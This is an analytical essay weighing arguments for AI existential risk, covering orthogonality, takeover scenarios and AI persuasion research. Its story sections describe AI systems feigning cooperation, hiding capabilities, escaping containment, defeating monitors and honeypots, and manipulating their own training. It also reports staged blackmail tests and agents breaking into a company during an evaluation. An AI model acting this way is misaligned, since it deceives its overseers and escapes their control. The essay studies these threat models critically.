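A modest goal doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bostrom considers a machine that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still check that it counted correctly. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance of error and each check halves that chance. The first check adds half a percentage point of certainty, the second adds a quarter, and the gains keep shrinking but never reach zero. A machine with no penalty for checking would therefore go on checking, and acquiring resources to check with, indefinitely.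 If each check carried a penalty equal to the value of a hundredth of a percentage point of certainty, the machine would stop after six. Much therefore depends on whether the designers give it a reason to stop.

Bostrom also says his claim about resources applies most clearly to a machine without serious rivals. A machine that faced competitors or lacked technology that made expansion easy might not find it worthwhile. The unchanged-society objection has some force here. Better monitoring, stricter laws or rival machines would not change the machine's aims, but they could make its resistance less likely to succeed, so a forecast that leaves them out may overestimate the danger.

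### "Grown, not crafted"

Bostrom mostly imagined designers who choose a machine's goal and may choose badly. Yudkowsky and Soares think that today's developers can't reliably choose it, because AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Kraus (2025) explains this phrase in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security website Lawfare. To build a language model, engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure. A fairly simple algorithm then adjusts those numbers over several months as it processes trillions of words. The final numbers, or *weights*, determine how the model behaves, but nobody can predict that behaviour by looking at 500 billion of them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour.

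They use the word "want" without implying feelings. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and exploits mistakes, so they describe it as wanting to win. Training favours whatever helps a system succeed, and a system that succeeds at difficult tasks will tend to act as if it wants something. Companies have a commercial reason to strengthen this tendency, since customers will pay for AI agents that pursue a goal without constant instructions.

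Training acts on a system's behaviour and doesn't separately measure the aim behind it. If engineers train an assistant on users' ratings, a system that aims to help people and one that aims to get high ratings will give the same answers as long as helping is the best way to get a high rating. The difference appears when the system finds a way to forge the ratings. By then it may be too capable for engineers to correct easily.

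Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence that aims diverge in this way comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced, yet people use contraception. It also gave people a taste for sugar that helped them find nourishing food, and they now enjoy ice cream and sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. Hanson (2025), reviewing the book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarises its argument that knowing how selection or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want in other conditions.

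On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares added that an AI could behave well throughout its training and reveal its real preferences only after it had gained many more options. He compared this to the human diet. Somebody watching early humans would have seen them eating more or less the foods they needed. Their enthusiasm for honeycomb might have hinted at a sweet tooth, but the mismatch between what they liked and what they needed became obvious only when people were clever enough to create new foods.

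The example of evolution makes it plausible that a machine's aims will differ from the intended ones, but it is an imperfect guide to how much. Kraus points out that no engineer supervised natural selection, paused it to check progress, or devised clever tests and made changes. A LessWrong post, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, proposes that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. Breeders who want tame dogs can reject the ones that bite, and they have mostly succeeded.

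Selective breeding seems a closer comparison than evolution for the systems companies train now. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, because breeders also select on behaviour, and no dog has become more intelligent than its breeder. Evolution did not fail completely either, since many people still want children and most enjoy food that nourishes them. The analogy with evolution supports a prediction that some aims will go wrong, but not that none of the intended aims will survive.

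### Useful, worth trading with, or kept as pets

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to most suggested reasons why a machine with strange aims might keep people alive by arguing that people are almost never the most efficient way to achieve those aims. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the book's online supplement, they give the example of a superintelligence that cares about symmetry. People are roughly symmetrical and make symmetrical things such as car wheels, but the machine could rearrange the atoms in human bodies and cities into more symmetrical things, or into factories that produce such things faster.

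Even if the machine's idea of symmetry happened to favour the human body, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person than to keep everybody now alive, and storing the clones in a small space would take fewer resources than letting them run around. The authors use chickens to argue that being useful may keep a species alive without giving it a life worth having. People need chickens for eggs, and the result is factory farms and birds bred to grow so much meat that some cannot walk. The authors apply the same reasoning to a plan by Elon Musk's company xAI, which hopes that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity will value people as a source of both.

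They also doubt that a machine would acquire human feelings just because those feelings are useful. Another page of the supplement, *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, gives an example. Any capable agent has to investigate unfamiliar things, but people do so partly because they enjoy it. A machine could instead estimate how much a piece of information would improve its decisions. It could then investigate as curious people do without valuing curiosity, either in itself or in anyone else.

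The suggestion about trade relies on *comparative advantage*, David Ricardo's principle that two parties can gain by trading even if one is better at producing everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 programs or build 100 chairs, while a person can write a hundredth of a program or build one chair. Building a chair takes the machine as long as writing a program. If it instead trades the person half a program for a chair, both gain.

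Yudkowsky replies in the essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that comparative advantage doesn't protect the weaker party. It shows that trade is better than no trade, but not that trade is better than robbery. Owners still sent their horses to glue factories once they had cars, and Europeans still took land from Native Americans. In the example, suppose the land and energy that support the person for an hour would let the machine build ten more chairs. Buying the person's chair saves the machine half a program, which it values at half a chair, so it gains twenty times as much by taking the land and energy.

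However, a machine that depended on people would lose a great deal by robbing them. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls AI *self-sufficient* when it is connected to enough factories, mines, power plants and robots to maintain itself and grow without human labour. Such a system would carry on even if a plague killed everyone. Until AI reaches that point, almost any final goal gives it a reason to keep a large number of people alive and working. How long that period lasts depends on how quickly people build the robots and factories, and on whether they let AI run them.

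The book's answer about pets is the weakest of the three, at least as a student, Dineen, summarizes it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)*. In that summary, an AI would not want people as pets because people are flawed. But people often keep flawed animals because they are fond of them. A better answer follows from the book's discussion of livestock. Owners have bred dogs to suit themselves, so a machine that wanted pets might breed or design something it liked better than present-day people.

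All these answers assume that the machine does not care about people for their own sake. The authors accept that an AI that cared about human welfare could treat people well, but *Resources for Chapter 5*, an introduction to that part of their supplement, says that AI is unlikely to care "even a small amount". Yet a small amount might be enough. Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a machine that could use the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. Yudkowsky is right that the small size of a sacrifice is not in itself a reason to make it. But companies train their models on human writing and then train them further to be helpful, and it is not obvious that this would leave the models with no concern for people. The concern might survive in a distorted form, as the human taste for nourishing food survives in the taste for ice cream, and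 people might not like how a machine with that kind of concern treated them.

### Two senses of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, doubt that one machine can be both intelligent enough to escape human control and unable to question its goal. They reduce the case for danger to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
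2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They accept both premises, but think each is true only under a different sense of "intelligence". In the premise about control, the word means *general intelligence*, the whole range of human mental abilities and more. In the premise about goals, it means *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

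In their view, using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout does not save the argument. A machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals, as people do. Somebody brought up to spend their life counting grains of sand could come to see that it was a waste of time, and a superintelligence could do the same. A machine with purely instrumental intelligence may be no threat. Programs already play Go far better than any person, but they have no information about the world beyond the board.

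Müller and Cannon then imagine a much more powerful Go program, AlphaGo+++. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that it could improve its chances by killing everyone. They ask why a program capable of those thoughts couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Believers in the danger seem to draw an arbitrary line between the thoughts the machine can and can't have.

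The best reply comes from Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could have all of these thoughts, but denies that having them would change its goal. The machine can only judge another goal by the standard of its present one. If its goal is to make paperclips, it will judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by how many paperclips would result, so it will nearly always keep the goal it has.

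On this view, a Go program could understand that killing everyone would cause suffering and still have no reason to act on that knowledge. A machine can even change its goal when doing so serves the original one. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger machine threatens to destroy a paperclip maker and all the paperclips it can find, but offers to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if the maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The maker accepts because that leads to more paperclips.

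One of Müller and Cannon's own illustrations supports this reply. They contrast a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general thinks more broadly than the soldier but gives up only an intermediate goal and still wants to win the war, so instrumental intelligence is enough to explain the decision.

Häggström concedes that his reply could fail if an objective morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and discovering it compels the agent to act on it. He doubts that all three hold, but does not rule it out. Bostrom had already noted that a machine might be excellent at planning and still lack whatever ability moral understanding requires. Even a moral machine might not spare people, because if the correct morality were to maximise pleasure, the machine might convert human bodies into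 matter that experiences pleasure more efficiently.

A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that objective morality would restrain any superintelligence should lower the probability of the disaster by about a fifth, which still leaves most of the danger. Häggström puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10%.

Häggström's reply removes the contradiction Müller and Cannon thought they had found, but it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. He admits that this is somewhat circular. He also discusses Armstrong's suggestion that a machine's goals might drift until they settle at one of a limited number of end points, in which case developers would have to start the machine close to a good end point. Whether trained systems have stable goals, drifting goals or only loosely connected habits depends on the systems themselves and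 can't be settled by defining intelligence.

### What tests of existing models can show

Soares sees signs of trouble in the systems people already use. On Clearer Thinking, he mentioned AIs that threatened reporters and AIs that tried to escape the lab under certain test conditions. In 2025, Anthropic published a study in which AI models resorted to blackmail in staged settings. The result shows that training has not reliably prevented harmful behaviour, but because the researchers chose the circumstances, it can't show how often models would do the same in ordinary use. In a case that was not staged, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

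Blackmail in a test doesn't show that a model has a lasting aim. The model might threaten somebody because it is protecting a goal, or because the situation resembles stories in its training data where a character makes threats. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that good behaviour in training is poor evidence of good aims, and the same reasoning makes bad behaviour in a test poor evidence of a settled bad aim. Such behaviour is still a reason for caution, because a capable system could do harm with or without a settled aim.

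Other experiments test whether AI can help correct such failures. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published work on automated researchers mitigating ten alignment failures. Kraus considers such help perhaps the most important reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right, and that an AI able to solve the problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. An experiment on known failures can test automated researchers only where people can recognise a success, so it can't test them on a failure that nobody has noticed or that a superintelligence is trying to hide.

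Yudkowsky and Soares argue that all tests on existing models have the same limitation. People can safely test an AI only if it can't kill everyone when the test goes badly, so the first AI that could do so will be operating under new conditions. They compare alignment to building space probes, whose faults may appear only after launch, when nobody can reach them. Kraus replies that analogies can support either side. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI is harder to make safe than nuclear weapons, but he answers that nuclear weapons developed from explosives, whereas AI has so far developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants.

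Kraus also asks why there should be a sharp break between the AIs that are weak enough to study and the first one that is strong enough to take over. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can use one to test and correct the next, and methods that worked before have a good chance of working again, though they may fail if capability jumps. Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence about the machine's aims therefore depends partly on the rapid improvement that Thorstad and others dispute, and partly on what developers do with the time they have. In their book's story, the company that builds the dangerous machine does no real safety testing, which Kraus finds unrealistic today and even less plausible in a future with AI that capable.

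## How the machine takes power, and what society looks like in the stories

A machine with the wrong aims can harm everyone only if it can overcome the people who try to stop it. Kraus, writing in Lawfare, treats whether it could as a separate question from alignment and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled it. Like several earlier authors, they answer it partly with a story. These stories also show what kind of society each author had in mind, so they are the best evidence for or against the objection that the books leave out social change.

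### Four takeover stories

Barrat begins *Our Final Invention* with the "Busy Child", an AI that runs on a supercomputer and rewrites its own program every few minutes. Each rewrite makes it 3% more intelligent, and within two days it is a thousand times as intelligent as any human. These figures are consistent, since a thousandfold gain at 3% a time takes about 234 rewrites, or one every 12 minutes. Its makers had let it collect a huge amount of data from the internet, but they cut the connection before its intelligence began to grow rapidly, so it has to persuade or trick people into letting it out. Barrat gives the story no fixed ending, but he considers what the machine might do once free, including taking apart people and everything else on Earth for raw material.

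Bostrom's story in *Superintelligence* has no characters. He divides it into four phases:

1. *Pre-criticality.* Researchers build a "seed AI". At first it depends on them for improvements, but it gradually does more of the work itself.
2. *Recursive self-improvement.* The AI becomes better at designing AI than the researchers are, and an intelligence explosion follows. By the end it far exceeds people at strategy, social manipulation, hacking, research and making money.
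3. *Covert preparation.* It makes a long-term plan and hides its abilities behind a show of cooperation. If its makers have isolated it, it persuades them to connect it to the internet, or hacks its way out.
4. *Overt implementation.* Once it is strong enough, it stops hiding. It may kill people directly, or it may ignore them and destroy their habitat with its construction projects.

In the opening chapter of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark describes the Omega team, a secret group inside a large technology company. The team builds Prometheus, an AI that is good at designing AI, and by the afternoon of its first day it has redesigned itself several times. The team keeps it off the internet and uses it to make money, at first on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where customers pay people to do small online tasks. The team then produces films and television series, sells inventions through front companies,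 launches news channels, and finally influences elections. In the end it runs the world through a single alliance. Prometheus stays under control throughout, so this is a story about people taking power with a machine's help. Later in the book, Tegmark considers how Prometheus might break out.

Yudkowsky and Soares set their story in the near future, when a company called Galvanic has just finished training a model called Sable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a document by a team that retold the story on video, gives extracts. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 specialised chips for sixteen hours to work on mathematical problems. Sable reasons in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and each chip produces a hundred of them a second:

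$$100 \times 200{,}000 \times 57{,}600 \text{ seconds} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{12} \text{ vectors.}$$

During the run, Sable does as much thinking as a person would in about fourteen thousand years, if a vector is worth one English word. It works out how to influence its next round of training. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back to avoid attention. It escapes, later builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine, and causes a pandemic that comes in several waves. The survivors rely on AI and robots for more and more of their work. Sable eventually becomes superintelligent, and everyone dies when it uses the Earth's resources for its own purposes.

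| Story | How long it lasts | Advanced AIs | Who knows | Laws, markets, media and defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy Child (2013) | Two days to superintelligence; no timetable after that | One | Its makers | An isolated laboratory, and almost nothing about the world outside |
| Bostrom's four phases (2014) | No dates | One | Its makers, who misjudge it | The internet, people whom it can persuade or hire, perhaps automated defences; no particular laws |
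| Omega team (2017) | A day for the first redesigns, months to build a media business, longer to win political power | One | The team | The online marketplaces, entertainment industry, news media and elections of 2017 |
| Sable (2025) | Sixteen hours for the first run; no firm date for the end | One, with copies and specialised versions | Galvanic knows the model but not its plans | The AI companies, chips, safety tests and internet security of about 2025 |

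### Where society has changed and where it has not

Barrat based the Busy Child's hardware on the computers of his own time. It runs at 36.8 petaflops (36.8 quadrillion calculations a second), slightly faster than the top supercomputer of mid-2013, which ran at about 34. The story describes very little of the society around the machine. No inspector visits the laboratory, no rival company has a similar machine, and the public plays no part. The effect is much the same as if Barrat had described the society of 2013, because nobody outside the laboratory can intervene.

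Tegmark's setting is unmistakably 2017, and part of his plot depends on that. The Omega team earns its first money by having Prometheus secretly do small tasks that customers think people are doing, which works only while such tasks are hard to automate. Anyone can now buy access to language models that do many of them, so a team that tried this today would face cheap competition. Tegmark could easily give the team another source of income, but the example shows how earlier and weaker AI can spoil a later machine's plan. His society changes a great deal, with new technologies, media and governments, but only once Prometheus is at work.

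The objection applies less well to Bostrom. His four phases have no date or country, but in a later chapter he describes decades of gradual progress before the dangerous machine appears. Driverless vehicles, household robots and military drones come into use, and accidents lead to calls for more oversight. Then the systems become safer as they become more intelligent, a large industry grows up around them, and those who gave early warnings look foolish. People wrongly conclude from this experience that smarter AI is safer, so when a much more capable AI behaves well in its tests, its makers trust it and release it. Bostrom changes only how people deal with AI, not the rest of their lives, but he clearly allows for social change and thinks it would help the machine.

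Sable, the machine in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, belongs to a later time than the society around it. AI in Context list several of its abilities that today's most powerful models lack: a humanlike long-term memory, reasoning in vectors, and performance that improves as more chips work in parallel as one mind. They think these could plausibly exist within a few years. Their 40-minute video, which 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* accompanies with further reading, makes Sable more like a present-day model, reasoning in words and running as many separate copies. So the objection that the story leaves out social change does apply, but only to a gap of a few years. It would matter far more if the story were set in 2060 with the companies and safety tests of 2025.

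All four stories have a single advanced AI, which is probably their most important assumption about society. A government with hundreds of capable AI systems of its own would be in a very different position from the Busy Child's guards.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares say about Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *One Extinction Scenario*, part of their online supplement, that the story "isn't a prediction". A story can be unlikely even if every step in it is plausible. They think the ending is easier to predict than the route, because many routes lead to it. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, also in the supplement, they add that their case rests on the arguments in Part I of the book. Showing that a detail of the Sable story is unrealistic would therefore refute the book only if the detail also mattered on most other routes.

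Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose the setting because it is "plausible and easy to write". They don't know whether such a situation will arise soon, but they started the story as close to the present as possible because a later setting would need more invented technology. Each invention could turn out wrong, and all of them would distract the reader. They compare the problem to describing the present day to somebody in 1925, when most people had never listened to a radio, driven a car or seen a refrigerator. Explaining social media or obesity would require changing the listener's whole view of the world. They expect the real future to be just as strange, and they call their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

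This comes close to accepting the objection that the story leaves out social change. They know that society will be different and left the differences out for the reader's sake, but they deny that the differences would change the ending.

They also sketch three other ways for the story to start. In one, a breakthrough in memory or learning produces an AI far more capable than any before it. In another, progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. In the third, AI gradually spreads through the economy without any breakthrough. It often does things that nobody quite intended, and people find workarounds. Things go mostly well until one ordinary day, when the AIs have become strong enough to cut people out if they act together.

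That last opening gives real weight to social change, and it would have been a harder test of their argument. People in it have spent years finding and fixing faults in AI. The story would have to explain why all that experience fails on the Tuesday, which would take more than a paragraph.

*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* is their most direct answer to the objection. They say "We can hope so", and consider two improvements. Governments could require laboratories that sell custom DNA to check orders for dangerous material, and the world could greatly improve its computer security. They doubt that either would be enough. A laboratory in a country with weaker rules might accept a suspicious order for a high enough price. Foreign spies can listen to American officials' calls through the telephone network, a problem regulators are struggling to fix. An AI clever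 enough to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would probably be dangerous itself. And if people did close these routes, a superintelligence would find others, perhaps ones nobody can anticipate.

The last point is hard to answer, because no list of defences can cover a method nobody has thought of. But it applies to a machine that is already superintelligent, and for much of the story Sable isn't. The authors kept it relatively unintelligent for as long as they could. During that time it has to hide, gather resources and avoid alarming anybody, and better security or more watchful institutions could make a real difference. The authors think that people can realistically stop a superintelligence only before it exists, and that extra time helps if humanity uses it to change course. So a decision not to build the machine is one kind of social change that they allow to alter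 the ending.

They chose a single AI for similar reasons. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they say that AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player without a handicap, and ChatGPT were each almost alone in their class when they appeared. Rivals were not far behind, but small differences can have large effects. They give the example of a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.98 new ones on average, the reaction shrinks to about two billionths of its original size after a thousand rounds, while at 1.02 it grows to about 400 million times its original size. They suspect that AI has a threshold like this, and like the one that separates humans from chimpanzees, though they say their argument doesn't require it.

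ChatGPT's lead is a weak precedent for an early lead deciding the future because, as the authors acknowledge, other companies caught up. A lead of a few months would decide the future only if the leading AI could become unstoppable in that time, which depends on the disputed question of takeoff speed. The authors also say that a story about several AIs would have been harder to write, since it would have filled up with factions and their politics. They doubt that having several AIs would matter much in the later stages, because the AIs could cooperate with one another and leave nothing for people unless one of them already cared about human beings.

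*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says the takeover was meant to be especially slow and comprehensible. In a faster version, Galvanic would simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story would have gone straight from its start to its last chapter. The authors consider that version entirely plausible but thought readers would find it less believable. They are more committed to the ending, which *Part II*, the supplement's page for this part of the book, calls their "actual best guess" about what is physically possible. That guess is about the technology a superintelligence could build, and it includes little about the society that would face it.

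### How careful is Galvanic?

Kraus's objection that Galvanic does no real safety testing is too harsh on the story. The extracts in the AI in Context document describe Galvanic as diligent, with half a dozen methods of preventing escape, all of which it has checked on earlier models. The methods fail because Sable develops a way of thinking they were not designed for, so the alarm doesn't go off. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* mentions AI supervisors and honeypots, which are traps that tempt a model to misbehave while people watch. The authors included these precautions so that readers would not put Sable's success down to a cynical view of AI companies.

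Yet the plot depends on Galvanic making a mistake. The company could have connected fewer chips, or shut Sable down at the first warning. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* calls the carelessness of the company and of humanity "one of the weakest points in the story", but defends it as realistic and predicts that real companies will make more mistakes, and stupider ones. It points out that people said nobody would be foolish enough to connect a capable AI to the internet, and then companies did.

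They also argue that the most reckless company matters most. If three companies refuse to build a superintelligence and a fourth goes ahead, the world still gets one. This is true if nothing outside the companies restrains the fourth. A licensing law, an inspector with the power to switch off a data centre, or an insurer that refused to cover the project could change the result. Institutions like these might exist in a few years, but the story leaves them out. They might fail or never exist, but a forecast needs to include the reasons.

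### Does intelligence bring power?

The stories assume that a machine can turn intelligence into power. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) tried to prove this by arguing that more intelligent machines will dominate people as people dominate other animals. He ruled out strength and speed as the explanation for human dominance because many animals are stronger and faster than people. He told readers to expect "a life of slavery", with human farms and perhaps human pets.

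One of his own examples counts against the simplest form of this argument. He imagines the birth of a superhuman with a thousand times normal human brainpower, and says that people could probably kill this person and drop the body in the Thames. By his account, then, a thousandfold advantage is not enough for an isolated individual. The Busy Child has the same advantage after two days, alone in its disconnected computer.

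Warwick thought machines would do better because they would not be isolated. Networks could take over banking, the stock exchange and trade. If armies then connected intelligent networks to missiles and pilotless aircraft, the networks might decide to attack first, and a country that switched its own machines off would be defenceless. He thought people already depended on the internet too much to be able to switch it off. In an interview with Christopher, in *Kevin Warwick*, he attributed human dominance to intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it". That is more accurate, but it weakens the proof, because if machines need power as well as intelligence, their intelligence alone doesn't show that they will get power.

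In his review of the revised edition of Warwick's book, *In the Mind of the Machine*, the cyberneticist Andrew (1999) noticed a related problem. For most of the book, Warwick equates intelligence with the power to dominate. This makes it true by definition that a more intelligent machine would dominate, but it doesn't show whether a machine that is better at mathematics or planning would do so. Warwick later conceded part of this. According to Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines*, his book *QI* argues that intelligence still has no commonly accepted definition or measure, though he continued to believe that it explains human dominance over other species.

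In the fullest reply, *How to Avoid a Robot Takeover* (2000), Blay Whitby and Kane Oliver accept that machines could come to rule people as tyrants, but deny that this is inevitable or even probable. They give two main reasons. First, the most intelligent or knowledgeable people have never ruled human societies. Other things matter at least as much in gaining power, and academics may overrate intelligence because they have a lot of it. Second, writers on the subject assume that machines will want to dominate. Gaining power over people would take a great deal of effort, and Whitby and Oliver ask why a machine would bother. They suspect that the writers are projecting human motives onto machines.

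The point about rulers is true, but it compares people with people, and Warwick was comparing species. The difference in intelligence between the most intelligent person alive and everyone else is small next to the difference between people and chimpanzees. Similarly, the tallest professional basketball players are not always the best, but a team of six-year-olds would lose to any of them. So the weak link between intelligence and political power among humans doesn't show that the link would be weak for a machine far more intelligent than any human. Whitby could reply that this argument treats intelligence as a single scale, like height, a view he and Oliver reject. A machine might be much better than people at some things but worse at others that matter for gaining power.

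The point about motives was stronger in 2000 than it is now, because instrumental convergence gives a machine a reason to seek control even without a humanlike love of power. But Whitby and Oliver's remark about effort still partly holds, since control is useful to the machine only if the benefits outweigh the effort.

Whitby and Oliver also discuss an argument by the social scientist Perri 6 (the numeral is his surname). As they report it, he thought machines would need three things to take over: a vast knowledge of the real world, good judgement, and the ability to act together. Acquiring the knowledge would take a lot of resources. Judgement and joint action require more than logic, because people cooperate through shared culture, and purely rational agents find cooperation harder. Machines could acquire these abilities only by becoming full members of human society. They would then gain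 power as people do, by means that people generally regard as legitimate.

Whitby and Oliver thought this a powerful argument but not a proof, and mentioned research suggesting that purely rational programs could learn to cooperate. Part of the argument has since weakened, because language models have absorbed a great deal of knowledge from existing text at a cost that companies are willing to pay. Perri 6's conclusion has held up better. Machines that gained power by legitimate means would not need a secret escape or a pandemic. People would have let them manage companies, advise ministers and perhaps own property, and might end up sidelined without any moment of takeover. This could happen only in a society that had already changed considerably.

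Whitby and Oliver also compared a takeover to a game of chess, twenty-five years before Yudkowsky and Soares used Stockfish to argue that people would lose. Chess has a closed board, fixed rules, and players who want to win, and Whitby observes that none of these is guaranteed in a takeover. The lack of fixed rules could help either side. People can pass a law or disconnect a data centre, and a machine may find a move that nobody had considered.

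### Speed, copies and cooperation

The best answer to Whitby and Oliver is that machines can do things human geniuses can't. A machine can think much faster than a person. Warwick's superhuman ends up in the Thames because there is only one of them, in one place, but a machine can copy itself, or its owner can copy it, onto every suitable computer available. The copies can share what they learn, and if they all pursue the same goal, they have less reason than people do to cheat one another. Yudkowsky and Soares give Sable all of these advantages, and describe it as more like 200,000 brains with shared memories than 200,000 people talking.

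These advantages are considerable but limited. Fourteen thousand years of thought in one night would help Sable with mathematics and planning, but it would not make a factory finish sooner or tell Sable the result of an experiment that nobody has done. The defenders can use the same advantages. Andrew says that the relevant comparison is between a breakaway group of machines and people working with loyal machines, and he found a takeover rather less likely on that basis. Much depends on whether the AI systems that people already use stay loyal when a more capable one appears. If the loyal machines are about as capable as the rebels and much more numerous, speed and copying help people. If they side with the rebels, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, people are worse off than if they had no such machines at all.

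### A test of persuasion

Persuasion is one route from ability to power, and researchers have tested it quite directly. The Busy Child and Bostrom's machine may have to talk their guards into letting them out, and Prometheus helps its owners win over whole electorates. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford, compares AI's ability to persuade with that of skilled people. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not adjust the tests to fit the results.

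The AI systems competed against ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters from the world championships. The experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised live for hours, and could win bonuses of £1,000, but the AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. In the final experiment, the researchers measured real donations to the charity Save the Children, and AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

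The AI's advantage seems to come from producing more information in less time. When the researchers made an AI reply at human speed, in messages of human length, coached experts could match it. Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), quotes the researchers' conclusion that training people "does not appear to close that gap". The two findings are compatible because coaching can't make people type as fast as a machine.

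This supports the answer to Whitby and Oliver, because persuasion is one of the things besides raw intelligence that bring people power, and AI is already better at it than experts under these conditions. The advantage comes largely from speed, which copying would multiply. Suppose a canvasser raises £10 from every hundred conversations and an AI raises £30. A thousand copies of the AI, each holding as many conversations as one canvasser, would raise as much as 3,000 canvassers if they could find enough people willing to talk to them.

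Finding those people may be the hard part. The experiments used text conversations, so the experts could not use a face, a voice or a long acquaintance. Giving money to a well-known children's charity is also a much smaller step than breaking an employer's security rules. In the stories, the machine often succeeds by deception. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion, in which people hear reasons they can check and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deception, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the other. Simon also thinks turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest.

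Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar conclusion for the research group Forethought. He thinks that today's systems probably do not out-persuade professionals outside the lab, and that researchers understand AI's persuasive ability much less well than its ability in mathematics or computer security. He defines persuasion broadly to include building relationships, capturing attention, creating new ideologies and deceiving people, most of which are hard to test in a short exchange. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes an earlier and larger study, with more than 76,000 participants, 19 models and over 700 political issues. That study also relied on experimental conversations with AI, so Linch's doubt about persuasion outside the lab still applies despite its size.

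A machine would need to persuade fewer people if society had already come to depend on it. Warwick expected people to lose control of the internet by giving it more intelligence and more to do until they could no longer switch it off. Whitby and Oliver, who thought a takeover improbable, agreed that it would become much more likely if intelligent devices were everywhere. They wanted people to make the final decisions and the public to look closely at any government order that required citizens to use a particular technology. When they presented the paper, somebody objected that homes are already full of electric motors, which show no sign of taking over. They replied that intelligent devices, unlike motors, can communicate and run new software, so a gradual spread of new functions could suddenly become a "functional gallop". A society that had changed in this way before superintelligence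 arrived would be easier to take over than the one in the stories.

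## The objection that society will have changed by then

Whitby and Oliver worried that a society full of intelligent devices would be easier to take over. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects social change to help people, because by the time anybody can build a superintelligence, people will have lived with many lesser machines and adjusted both the machines and the world around them. He accuses people who forecast disaster of leaving this out.

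### Brooks's argument

Brooks ran the AI laboratory at MIT and co-founded iRobot, the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In an essay on his website, Brooks (2017) listed seven mistakes people make when they predict the future of AI, and MIT Technology Review printed a shorter version a month later. He called the sixth "Hollywood scenarios".

He observed that in many science-fiction films, the world is just as it is today except for one new thing. This makes sense for an alien invasion, which nothing on Earth leads up to, but less sense for a technology, because other technologies develop at the same time. In *Bicentennial Man* (1999), a walking, talking robot serves a man breakfast, and the man then picks up a printed newspaper. The film-makers imagined a machine that could see, converse and act like a person, but did not ask how else the world would have changed while engineers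 were learning to build it.

Brooks thinks many AI researchers and commentators have the same blind spot, especially those who expect machines to get out of control and kill people. He says arrogant, unpleasant machines will come first, followed by quite annoying ones, then really grumpy ones, then ones somewhat less intelligent and belligerent than a superintelligence that wants to be rid of humanity. These will all arrive long before such a superintelligence, so people will have a lot of experience with them by the time the dangerous machines are possible.

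Brooks says people will also adjust their surroundings to the machines as they go, but he does not rule out difficulties. In the magazine's version, he says the difficulties "will not be sudden and unexpected". On his website, he is more cautious and says only that they will be less sudden and unexpected than many people think.

He took a second example from the economist Tim Harford. In *Blade Runner* (1982), the detective Rick Deckard falls in love with Rachael, an artificial woman so lifelike that only specialised equipment can distinguish her from a human. Harford, quoted in Inverse, describes how Deckard invites her out for a drink: "He calls her up from a payphone." The film is set in 2019. When that year came, most people carried a mobile phone, and nobody had built anything like Rachael.

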